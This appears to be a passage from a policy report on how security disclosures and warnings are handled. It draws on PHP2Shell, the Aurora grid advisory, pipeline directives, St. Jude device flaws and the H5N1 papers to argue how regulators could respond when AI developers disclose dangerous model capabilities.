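The most visible disruption came from precautions. British, European and American security agencies had advised organizations that could not patch immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down some systems, temporarily cutting off some readers from parts of Wikipedia. Websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cyber center also went offline (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline too.

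Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Given what officials knew that day, it probably didn't. Attackers were plainly trying to break in, and because a patch existed, most sites needed to stay down only until they had installed it. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judges that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. The absence of break-ins doesn't settle whether the industry overreacted, because the filters, the shutdowns and the difficulty of the attack all contributed to it. A bank supervisor who had known about the flaw a week earlier could at least have asked banks which services ran on PHP and arranged for them to patch at night.

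Two days after the patches were released, another serious PHP flaw became public before a fix was ready (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). PHP's November 19 updates fixed seven critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### More reports than maintainers can fix

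Coordinated disclosure depends on the software's maker having someone free to fix the flaw. Mozilla could put more than 100 people on Firefox's flaws, but few open-source projects have nearly that many. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small team of volunteers and paid contractors. Between July 1 and October 14, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports as duplicates, harmless or impossible to reproduce, and it still had a backlog. Daubois attributes the growth in reports to AI tools, which make them much easier to write. The team uses AI to group and check reports, but a person reviews every patch.

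GitHub, where many projects keep their code, also had a backlog and was taking weeks to review some of the advisories that projects submitted. PHP avoids that wait because it assigns its own reference numbers, but many smaller projects can't. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written partly for people who look after a project in their spare time, advises maintainers to acknowledge a report quickly and promise only what they can deliver. The maintainer and the finder have to agree on a publication date themselves, because GitHub's advisory form has no field for one.

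Even valid reports arrived faster than software makers could patch the flaws. Risky Bulletin reported that six weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the company and its partners had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, 6,202 of which Anthropic classed as high or critical severity. Reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 of these serious flaws, and makers had patched almost 100. At that pace, patching the confirmed flaws alone would take nearly two years. The real pace was probably faster, because many makers had only just received their reports, but Anthropic also expected the number of confirmed flaws to reach 3,900.

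A fixed disclosure deadline works badly when flaws arrive faster than a project can fix them. Suppose a project can fix four flaws a month and receives 20 genuine ones at once. With a 45-day deadline, it fixes six and the other 14 become public without a patch. With a 90-day deadline, it fixes 12 and eight remain unpatched. The finder can stagger the deadlines or, better, send a tested patch with each report. Delaying disclosure is less safe than it used to be, because others with similar models may find the same flaws. Three teams reported the PHP error within two weeks, and OpenAI expects findings like these to increase sharply.

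Sector regulators don't need secret information to ask large firms which volunteer-run projects their services rely on, or to encourage those firms to pay for maintenance. That would have helped PHP in 2024, when a few more specialists might have finished the repair before anyone found the attack.

### What carries over to a model's capability

Developers can't patch away an AI capability as they would a software flaw. Disclosure deadlines are also hard to copy, because they depend on an outsider who knows about a flaw and can publish it if the maker delays. The developer of an unreleased model is both the finder and the maker, so no outsider has that leverage unless the developer tells an authority.

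Secrecy also matters less for a capability than for a software flaw. A hint about PHP was enough for a skilled team to find the flaw overnight, but a rival who hears that a model can write exploits still has to build such a model, which takes much longer. A regulator can therefore send out general advice almost immediately without helping attackers much.

A time limit could work for AI capabilities too if it applies to the authority that receives the disclosure. The regulator could tell the developer at the start that it will inform all the firms it supervises after a fixed period, even if testing is unfinished. Otherwise, a few large banks could know for months while small ones wait. The limit should be short because AISI estimates a lead of four to seven months over open models. A 45-day limit would use between a fifth and a bit over a third of that lead, and a 90-day limit between two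 fifths and three quarters.

The drawback is that a developer who dislikes the deadline may not disclose at all. CERT/CC deals with a similar problem by negotiating dates in difficult cases. Project Zero's practice suggests another compromise. The regulator could announce early that it has received a disclosure about, say, hacking ability, and give the date on which it will release details. Naming the developer may be unwise at that stage if it would move markets.

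A neutral coordinator seems more necessary for AI capabilities than for software flaws. In the PHP case, OpenAI ran the program that found the first attack, led the coalition that responded, and gave the maintainers one of its restricted security tools. That worked tolerably well because the maintainers controlled the fix and the release. A capability disclosure has no maintainers, so the developer would decide everything by default, including which firms get early access to its product. CERT/CC has the right kind of independence, but it checks flaws in products, and a coordinator for capabilities would need access to people who can test models.

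The rules on who is told first may be the most useful part of coordinated disclosure to copy. Under OpenAI's proposed plan, which draws on the PHP response, priority would depend on an organization's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret, with the same criteria applied to comparable organizations. These criteria can conflict, because small hospitals and utilities need the most time but have the fewest staff to protect a secret. Telling their software suppliers first would often be the best compromise, since one supplier can prepare many hospitals at once. In 2017, when there was no such rule, Intel's large customers learned of Meltdown and Spectre months before CERT/CC did.

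Both software embargoes also ended early, and in 2026 the participants disagreed about whether there was good reason to end theirs. The embargo gave PHP's maintainers control of the release, but Lorenc judged the evidence of attacks for himself. A capability agreement should list the events that would end the secrecy, such as a leak, a rival model with the same ability, or evidence that criminals have it, and name one person to decide whether they have happened.

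## Energy regulators and warnings of cyberattack

Nobody can repair the whole electricity grid at once, the way PHP's maintainers could write one patch for every website. Each utility has to protect its own equipment, and regulators have to check whether it has. American energy authorities took on this task in 2007, after a government experiment showed that a hacker could physically wreck a generator. The experiment was filmed, which made it much better evidence than most capability claims have. Even so, most of the utilities the authorities checked over the following year had not followed the advice on protecting their equipment.

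### The Aurora test and the notice to utilities

In early 2007 the Department of Homeland Security staged a mock cyberattack, code-named Aurora, that made a generator malfunction (Troutman Energy Report, *NERC Issues Aurora Alert*, 2010). The testers did the damage by remote command at the Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research center. At a September 2008 hearing, Rick Boucher, who chaired a House energy subcommittee, said an intruder could cause damage that would take months to repair (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats*, 2008). Engineers can usually restore power within hours or days after an ordinary blackout because the equipment still works, but a utility that loses a large generator may have to wait for someone to build a new one.

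NERC, which writes the grid's security standards, also ran the threat-sharing center now called the E-ISAC. On June 21, 2007, the center issued an advisory to companies that own or operate power plants and transmission lines. The advisory recommended some measures for the first 180 days and others for later. It also described emergency steps that utilities should prepare but hold back unless someone was exploiting the flaw. This was sensible given the uncertain danger, because preparing the steps took few resources and carrying them out could disrupt the grid.

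The advisory reached utilities late and left out much of what they needed, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008), the record of a May hearing. NERC had no complete list of the companies concerned and sent the advisory through five trade associations. One of its managers wrote that October that many key companies did not receive it until several weeks later. Boucher said in September 2008 that the advisory had gone to 1,800 owners and operators, but NERC had told the House in May that it compiled a list of that size only after sending the advisory.

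Utilities that did receive the advisory had trouble judging it. Three federal agencies had marked it "For Official Use Only", and James Langevin, who chaired the May hearing, criticized Homeland Security for not providing more technical details about the test. Staff from FERC, the federal regulator that oversees NERC, later interviewed more than 20 utilities, and all of them asked for more information about the attack and how to prevent it. Their caution was reasonable, since some thought certain measures could make their systems less reliable. Television had broadcast a video of the generator failing in the test, but the engineers responsible for real generators still lacked an adequate explanation.

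### What NERC told Congress

At an October 2007 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Cyber Threat to Control Systems*, NERC vice president David Whiteley testified that the recommended measures were complete or under way across about 75 percent of the transmission grid. When Langevin asked whether this was just anecdotal, Whiteley answered that NERC had "hard data".

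NERC did not have hard data. It had drafted a survey in the summer and cleared it with FERC on August 21, but the manager in charge had not sent it because he had no good list of recipients. He had talked informally with people at large utilities, without taking notes, and received a few written reports. His email to NERC's leaders mentioned ten companies that had volunteered information, but NERC later gave Congress only three written submissions. The 75 percent figure was the share of the grid owned by the companies he had contacted. If a company told him it had started work, the figure included all of its lines.

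NERC sent the survey two days after the hearing. Of the measures that applied to the 133 companies that responded, 94 percent were complete or in progress, but only 60 percent were complete. Companies could answer only "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". NERC did not ask which plants they had protected, what they had done or when they would finish.

FERC wanted those details and planned to make every utility provide them. Utilities and their trade associations objected that the government might not be able to keep the answers secret, so FERC switched to voluntary interviews lasting six to eight hours each. By September 2008 it had checked 30 utilities and found that 23 had not complied with the advisory. One had given itself ten years to finish. Another had never changed the default user names and passwords on its control computers. Dingell said in *Statement of Congressman John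 D. Dingell, Chairman* that two or three of the 30 had adequately dealt with the flaw.

NERC's survey suggested that 94 percent of the work was done or under way, while FERC found that only seven of 30 utilities had complied. Joseph Kelliher, FERC's chairman, had told Congress in May that such different results could both be true because the two bodies asked different questions. That seems right, and it is a good reason for regulators to distrust a survey that asks firms only whether they have acted on a warning. FERC's long interviews with 30 utilities gave a much better picture than the 105 forms NERC collected.

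For eight months after Whiteley's testimony, members of Congress spent much of their effort finding out where the 75 percent came from. In June 2008, NERC conceded that the testimony had been "inaccurate and misleading". NERC would have been better off admitting in October 2007 that it did not know.

### Fast advice or binding rules

Kelliher told Congress that the law gave him two inadequate tools. NERC could send an advisory quickly, but utilities were free to ignore it. A reliability standard was binding, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the first set of cybersecurity standards had taken about three years to develop. NERC could write an urgent standard in about 60 days, but only through a public process that would also inform attackers. If NERC proposed a weak standard, FERC could only approve it or send it back, not rewrite it (FERC 2008).

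A binding rule can also encourage companies to avoid it. The first standards applied only to equipment that a utility itself identified as critical. Joe Weiss, a specialist in control-system security, claimed that one company had removed a power plant's ability to start without electricity from the grid because that was cheaper than complying. Engineers need such plants to restart the grid after a blackout, so if Weiss was right, the security rule had made the grid harder to restore. FERC had already told NERC to have outsiders check utilities' lists of critical equipment.

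Kelliher asked for the power to impose temporary standards whenever a national security or intelligence agency identified a threat. Congress did not pass the bill Boucher drafted in response, and in December 2015 it gave emergency powers to the energy secretary instead. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the secretary can order utilities to take protective measures for 15 days at a time, without a hearing. The law also protects sensitive information about the grid from public records requests. But an emergency declaration requires an attack or the imminent danger of one, so a report that an unreleased model could break into control systems probably would not qualify.

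### NERC's three alert levels

After Aurora, NERC improved its advisories. It built a contact list of more than 1,800 companies and adopted formal rules for alerts. It had wanted to call the strongest kind "Required Actions", but FERC made it choose another name. NERC's *About Alerts* describes three levels:

- A Level 1 alert, or Industry Advisory, gives information. Companies don't have to respond.
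- A Level 2 alert, or Recommendation to Industry, advises specific action. Companies may decide not to take it, but they have to report to NERC on what they are doing.
- A Level 3 alert, or Essential Action, covers steps that NERC considers essential to the grid. NERC's board has to approve it, and companies have to report on their progress.

None of these alerts is a binding standard, so NERC cannot fine a company just for not taking the recommended steps. But the alerts require companies to explain themselves, which the 2007 advisory did not.

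On October 13, 2010, more than three years after the first notice about Aurora, NERC used the middle level to send a recommendation to the companies registered with it, roughly 1,900 according to SC Magazine. Companies had to report by December 13 and then every six months until they had finished (NERC, 2010). This time they also got a restricted library of engineering documents, the kind of information that utilities had been asking FERC for since early 2008. In another recommendation that autumn, NERC said that failing to follow the advice would not be "the sole basis for an enforcement action".

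The Level 3 alert of May 2026 shows how the strongest kind of alert works, although it concerned the strain that data centers put on the grid, not hacking. Large data centers can switch to their own backup power within seconds when the voltage dips, which leaves the grid with too much electricity. In one case, a fault on a single transmission line coincided with the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Cuthrell (2026) reports in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* that NERC had sent a Level 2 alert in 2025 and learned from the replies that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. NERC then issued the Level 3 alert.

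The May alert told grid companies to collect detailed data on how data centers use electricity, set up direct communication with the centers, and study the effects of their power use. NERC will combine the American companies' progress reports into an anonymized report for FERC, and may also use them to shape future standards. The alert did not bind the data centers, because they were not registered with NERC. NERC is developing a new registration category for those that draw at least 20 megawatts. Some AI developers might then come under NERC's rules for the first time, but the rules would cover only their buildings' power use, not their models' capabilities.

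### The pipeline orders after the Colonial attack

The government acted much faster, and imposed binding requirements, after criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, the company found that attackers had encrypted files on its business computers and were demanding a ransom. They had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial shut down the whole pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and many filling stations in the Southeast ran out of fuel.

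The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Until then it had relied on voluntary guidelines. But the law allows the agency to issue a security directive immediately, without public consultation, if it decides transport security requires one. The directive expires after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

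The TSA issued its first directive 20 days after the attack. It required operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 12 hours and to name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. Operators also had 30 days to compare their defenses with the voluntary guidelines and report the gaps. These requirements were public, and an operator could meet them without changing its control equipment.

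A second directive in July went much further, prescribing specific technical measures with deadlines. The TSA kept the text secret so that attackers could not learn which defenses to expect. Operators complained that its rules on passwords, access and patching were written for office computers. Some control equipment could not support them, and changing other equipment could interrupt the flow of fuel. The agency had consulted the industry only briefly. An operator that could not comply had to ask the TSA to approve an alternative, and the agency had few pipeline specialists to review the requests. The secrecy probably made matters worse, because fewer outside engineers could point out the mistakes.

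The TSA spent the next two years correcting this. In May 2022 it extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours. In July 2022 it replaced the prescribed measures with goals and published the new text. Operators had to separate their control networks from their office networks, limit access, watch for intruders and patch according to risk. Each operator could choose its own methods but needed the TSA to approve its plan. A further revision in July 2023 required operators to test parts of their emergency plans every year and to send in a schedule for checking all their defenses. In November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent rule to replace the temporary directives.

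The directives' main weakness was that the July 2021 one told pipeline operators what to do in too much detail, whereas the 2007 Aurora advisory had left utilities unsure what to do. The first directive, from May 2021, needed the fewest corrections because it mostly required information and a contact person. An energy regulator could safely ask for both within days of a capability disclosure, and wait to issue technical orders until engineers who run the equipment had reviewed them.

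### Old equipment and physical damage

Utilities have much less freedom to patch quickly than banks, which can often install an urgent patch overnight and undo it if something goes wrong. Aaron Larson of the trade magazine POWER points out that substations and control systems routinely run on software written years or decades ago. Patching it can require a planned outage, help from the manufacturer and sometimes regulatory approval, so the work takes months or years. For much of this equipment, utilities could not follow FS-ISAC's advice to banks to fix exposed flaws within hours or days.

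Testing is also riskier. In August 2006, excessive traffic on an internal network at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama made two pumps fail, and operators had to shut down the reactor by hand. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, found no sign of outside interference. A regulator that asked utilities to test their control systems with a model like Mythos could accidentally cause a similar failure. Kelliher gave a similar reason for caution in 2008, when Langevin asked whether FERC could require mock attacks on power companies. Utilities should therefore run such tests on spare equipment or a copy of the system, which small utilities may not have.

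The damage can also be harder to reverse. A bank can restore lost data from a good backup, but a utility cannot restore a wrecked generator that way. Still, a cyberattack does not always cause physical damage. When hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. According to Ball, no cyberattack had caused a loss of power in North America as of December 2025. That record is reassuring about past attackers, but few of them had anything like the models of 2026.

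Older equipment sometimes helps as well. In 32 of the 105 replies to NERC's 2007 survey, companies reported that none of the Aurora advice applied, commonly because they had no digital protective equipment that anyone could reach remotely. A better hacking model does not help an attacker much against a device that is not connected to anything. Larson similarly recommends that utilities separate equipment they can't patch soon from other networks, allow it to run only approved programs and watch it more closely. These measures work against undiscovered flaws, so they are a good response to a warning that names no specific flaw.

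Utilities do not always take basic precautions. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office examined TVA, the country's largest public power company. Almost all the office computers it checked lacked important patches or had weak security settings, and connections between networks could have let an intruder move from the office systems to the control systems. TVA is a federal company and had to follow stricter rules than private utilities. It accepted most of the 92 recommendations, and a consultant it hired to break into its control networks failed. But an energy regulator that hears about a dangerous new model should not assume that a utility's control systems are as isolated as its network diagram shows.

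### The response to frontier models in 2026

Little is publicly known about what energy authorities did about frontier models in 2026. S&P Global reports that the Trump administration contacted the utility industry when Anthropic, OpenAI and others seemed about to release models that could both defend and threaten critical infrastructure. Michael Coe, a vice president of the American Public Power Association, said that officials urged utility executives to talk with the AI companies about how the models would affect the industry. He did not describe any instructions or deadlines. This resembled the April meeting with the bank chiefs, though the public knows even less about who took part.

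The association had its own program, funded by the Department of Energy, to help public power utilities assess their security, including that of the systems that control physical equipment. It extended the application deadline from June 30 to the end of July. The program covers cybersecurity in general, so it is unclear how much was a response to the new models. In July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, which serves utilities along with other industries. The June executive order behind it directed agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools.

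FERC, NERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have issued no prominent public order, alert or guidance about frontier models. Neither has Ofgem, the British energy regulator, which did not sign the financial authorities' statement of May 15. Any of them may have written to companies privately. A private warning might be enough for a large utility with its own security team. But Aurora showed how hard it is to know whether a restricted notice has reached the right people, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone has acted on it.

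Energy officials had reasons to act by the summer. In April, CISA warned utilities that hackers linked to Iran might attack their control equipment, and in July it warned that Russian hackers were targeting network devices in energy and other industries. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial site. That result is weak evidence about how it would perform against a well-run power plant, but it gave officials enough reason to ask some questions.

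NERC could ask those questions with a Level 2 alert. It normally has to give FERC five business days' notice, or less in an emergency. An alert does not need to name a particular flaw. NERC has sent alerts about specific software problems, such as the Log4j flaw, but also one about preparing for possible Russian cyber activity. It could ask each company which control equipment outsiders can reach, how quickly staff could disconnect it, and when they last practiced running the system by hand. The answers would be useful even if the developer had exaggerated, and FERC could check them with a few dozen interviews like those of 2008. The main gap is that NERC has no authority over local distribution networks. A small-town utility that only delivers power to homes might have to rely on its trade association for the warning, as many companies did in 2007.

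## Health regulators and warnings about devices and biology

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over every company that sells medical devices in the United States, so its authority has no gap like NERC's. The agency had to use that authority in August 2016, when a security company claimed that hackers could attack the heart devices implanted in hundreds of thousands of patients. The people making the claim would profit if investors believed it.

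### A claim from people betting against the company

MedSec, a small security firm, found what it considered serious flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters Capital, an investment firm, instead of St. Jude. According to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News (2016), Muddy Waters hired MedSec as a consultant and agreed to pay it a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits. Muddy Waters then shorted St. Jude's stock, betting that the price would fall, and published a 34-page report on August 25.

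The report alleged that an attacker could drain a device's battery or interfere with its operation through Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that reads the implant and sends the data to the patient's doctor. Muddy Waters recommended disabling the implants' wireless communication, though it wrote that it knew of no "imminent threat to patient safety," according to Star Tribune's *FDA joins investigation into security of St. Jude medical devices* (2016). St. Jude was selling itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion, so it had a strong reason to deny the allegations. It called the report "false and misleading" the next day.

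The FDA also responded the next day, telling patients to keep using their devices as instructed and confirming that it was investigating with the Department of Homeland Security. MD+DI's *Are St. Jude Medical's Devices Secure?* quotes Suzanne Schwartz, the FDA official responsible for cybersecurity, as saying the agency took such allegations very seriously regardless of how it learned of them.

Nobody at the FDA could have known by then whether the claims were true, but the advice to keep the transmitter plugged in was sound either way. Nobody had documented a malicious attack on an implanted device outside experiments and demonstrations. The benefits of home monitoring were well established, and an international group of doctors had recommended it in 2015 because it quickly detects problems with the heart or the device. A patient who unplugged the transmitter to avoid a possible attack would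 have lost this monitoring and missed St. Jude's software fixes, which the company sent through the transmitter.

Doctors were divided. Hemal Nayak, a Chicago heart specialist who sat on MedSec's board, advised his patients to unplug their transmitters until St. Jude fixed the flaws. Henri Roukoz at the University of Minnesota left his patients' monitors on but was preparing a backup plan in case the allegations were true. Roukoz's approach seems better for a regulator too, since it takes little effort and saves time if the claim is true.

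### Disputed tests

Five days after the report came out, a University of Michigan team announced that it had repeated one of the experiments. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator, but the Michigan researchers got the same messages from a healthy defibrillator whose wires were not connected to heart tissue, according to the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). Kevin Fu, who led the work, said the evidence was inconclusive, not false.

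St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation, and that autumn Muddy Waters' lawyers hired outside experts, one of whom describes the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The team examined the claim that someone could modify a home transmitter to make a defibrillator deliver a shock, without first touching the patient. The experts watched MedSec do this and then did it themselves from several feet away. They also noted that MedSec had not shown how to take over the transmitters in patients' homes through the internet, so an attack on thousands of people at once remained hypothetical.

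The Michigan team and the experts on Muddy Waters' side tested different claims, and both seem to have been right. Anyone who judged the tests by who paid for them would have believed Michigan and dismissed the experts. MedSec and Muddy Waters had strong evidence for one allegation and weak evidence for another. A source that wants to cause alarm will probably often mix well-supported allegations with weak ones, so a regulator should check each allegation separately instead of deciding whether to trust the source as a whole.

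Financial interests may even have helped establish the facts, because Muddy Waters wanted to prove the flaws, St. Jude wanted to disprove them, and both could get the devices. When an AI developer warns about its own unreleased model, competitors might want to prove it wrong, but they don't have access to the model.

### What the FDA confirmed

On January 9, 2017, the FDA and Homeland Security publicly confirmed that the transmitter had vulnerabilities. St. Jude released a fix the same day, 137 days after the Muddy Waters report. Homeland Security's advisory, *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (ICS-CERT, 2017), credits MedSec with the discovery. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10 but states that only a highly skilled attacker could exploit it. St. Jude had reproduced the flaw, and an outside security firm had verified the fix.

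The FDA still judged that the transmitter did patients more good than harm, and told them to keep it plugged in to receive the fix (Fortune, 2017). The flaws that posed the greatest risk had been dealt with first, and others remained. MedSec's chief executive and Nayak both complained that some of these were serious, according to *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017). The short-seller Muddy Waters was right that the devices had flaws, but Mezher pointed out that it had also predicted recalls or a halt to sales, and neither had happened by then.

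In February FDA inspectors spent ten days at the company's plant in Sylmar, California. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), sent in April to Abbott, which had since bought St. Jude, describes an outside security assessment that St. Jude had commissioned in 2014. The assessors identified a universal unlock code built into the defibrillators as a hazard. St. Jude did not accurately reflect the findings in its risk ratings, so risks that the assessors considered poorly controlled looked acceptable on paper. The inspection showed, as no outside experiment could have, that the company had held evidence of a problem for more than two years when it called the Muddy Waters report false.

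The letter also criticized the company over a battery defect unrelated to hacking. Some defibrillator batteries could short out and run down early, and the FDA linked a death to the defect. St. Jude left that death out of 2014 presentations to its managers and medical advisers. It began a recall in October 2016, during the dispute over hacking, but doctors still implanted seven of the recalled devices that month. A regulator that concentrates on a dramatic new danger can easily neglect an ordinary one that is already killing people, but in this case the same inspection covered both.

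The FDA could read the 2014 assessment because it has the right to inspect device makers. A regulator dealing with an AI developer would have to ask whether anyone outside the company had tested the model and what they found.

### The risk of the update

Fixing the pacemakers was harder than fixing the transmitters. The FDA approved new software for them on August 23, 2017, and told the public six days later. About 465,000 Americans had an affected model. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the notice. The word "recall" in the title is misleading to lay readers, because the FDA advised against removing the devices. Patients would instead visit a clinic for an update that took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

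The notice gave the rates at which St. Jude's earlier updates had gone wrong. Multiplying those rates by 465,000 gives a rough estimate of how many updates would go wrong if every patient had one.

| What could go wrong | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old software reloads | 0.161 percent | About 750 |
| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023 percent | About 107 |
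| The device stops working completely | 0.003 percent | About 14 |

The FDA knew of no patient whom a hacker had harmed, so the prospect of about 14 pacemakers failing completely was a serious drawback of the update. Each patient's chance of complete failure was about 1 in 33,000, so the update made sense only if the patient's chance of being attacked over the device's remaining life was at least roughly that high. This comparison slightly exaggerates the danger of the update, because a failure in a clinic happens in front of a doctor, while an attack might happen anywhere. The FDA suggested that patients who depend on their pacemaker for every heartbeat have the update in a place equipped for temporary pacing.

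The agency left the decision to individual doctors and patients. It asked doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit and consider the age of the device, the patient's dependence on it and the patient's preference. Homeland Security gave the same advice in its notice, ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), and added that an attacker would have to be close to the patient.

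Most patients declined the update. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* reports that a quarter of 10,854 patients accepted it in one study, as did six of 155 (3.9 percent) in a Canadian study. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites what is probably the same larger study and adds that no pacemaker in it stopped pacing. This is weak evidence that the update is safe, because at a failure rate of 0.003 percent, about 2,700 updates would be expected to cause fewer than 0.1 failures.

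The FDA approved a similar update for the defibrillators in April 2018, according to RAPS, which also describes the pacemaker case as the agency's first recall over a cybersecurity risk. The notice offered an option to switch off the wireless link on older defibrillators that could not take the update. Muddy Waters had recommended switching it off for all patients in 2016, which was poor advice for those about to receive a repair but became reasonable for those whose devices could not be repaired. The process took almost 20 months from the first claim, far longer than defenders can expect to stay ahead of open-weight AI models.

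### The bird-flu papers

In the St. Jude case the FDA could publish its findings because they came with a fix. Health officials faced a warning without a fix in the fall of 2011, when two research teams submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu. The virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had shown in animals that it could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Public health officials needed to know that, but a terrorist or a hostile government might also have wanted to know how the scientists did it.

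The US government had funded the research, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. The board unanimously recommended that the authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the conclusions but omit the methods. Board members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. Because it was not binding, the Department of Health and Human Services passed it on in December as a request. The documents are collected in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

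Some of the most useful caution came from the scientists themselves. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, and the government agencies that did or funded such work joined them. The pause eventually lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It worked because few laboratories did this research and most of the people involved knew each other. A pause among AI developers would be harder to arrange because they compete for customers.

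Withholding the methods also kept them from laboratories in countries where the virus was spreading, which could have used the details to recognize dangerous strains. The government therefore announced that it would set up a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need, but one hundred days later it still had not done so. In *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), the board member Ken Berns explains that there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on." Meanwhile, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries, meeting at the World Health Organization in February, had called for full publication.

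The board met again on March 29 and 30. By then the authors had revised their papers and explained their results more clearly. Members heard new unpublished data and a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers did not appear to help anyone misuse the research in the near term. It expected the data to improve flu tracking and vaccine planning, and it worried that if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information, other countries would cooperate less with it. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research soon. It also doubted the benefits, because flu tracking systems could not yet detect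 a dangerous strain in time. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2.

The board's first decision was defensible given what it knew in December, and so was its change of mind. It is more worrying that 18 experts read the complete papers, questioned the authors for two days and still disagreed about whether one paper was dangerous. Health officials who receive a biological warning from an AI developer will probably have less evidence and less time, so they should expect to disagree and should set a date to review their first decision.

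The failed plan for secure sharing is also relevant to AI. Restricting a model to trusted partners is like withholding an experiment's methods, and it helps only if someone decides fairly who has a legitimate need. No agency wanted that job in 2012. Anthropic did it for Mythos in 2026, until the Commerce Department took over part of it in June.

### Developers' warnings about biology

AI companies have also warned that their models might help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, meant to stop it from giving extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Automated filters checked users' questions and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls protected the model from theft.

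Anthropic applied these measures to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its policy at the time required them for any model that reached a set level of ability or that Anthropic could not show was far enough below it. Anthropic wrote that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. A health official who read only the headline could easily have concluded that Opus 4 had reached that level, when Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out.

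Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it "High" for biological and chemical risk, the company's label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It was the company's first launch with that rating, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

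Anthropic and OpenAI still treated biology as a special risk in 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, passed biology questions to an older model. In August, OpenAI rated its updated GPT-5.6 models High for biology and cybersecurity. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its first model to reach "Critical," the level above High, in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

These ratings were public, so they were not strictly capability disclosures. It is unclear whether either company told a health authority beforehand. Anthropic's announcement mentions government partners but names no health agency. No health authority appears to have published a response to either 2025 warning or told hospitals or laboratories to act on it. Officials may have talked to the companies privately, or heard from the government laboratories that test models. An engineered epidemic could do far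 more harm than a stolen password, yet the public record of a response from health authorities is much thinner than that of the bank chiefs' meeting at the Treasury.

The ratings have also become less useful as warnings. Officials could tell from the first High rating in 2025 that something had changed. By August 2026, models for ordinary customers had the same rating, and a health agency that responded to each new one would be responding constantly. The agency would learn more if developers reported what a new model can do that the last one could not.

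### Why a biological warning is harder to act on

A regulator that hears about a software flaw can ask the maker for a patch, but there is no equivalent for people. Vaccines and drugs come closest, but new ones usually take months or years to develop, and a general warning doesn't identify which disease to target. In the meantime, authorities can check stockpiles, ask laboratories to report unusual cases quickly, and encourage companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers are buying. All of these measures would also help against a natural outbreak, but none would eliminate the danger.

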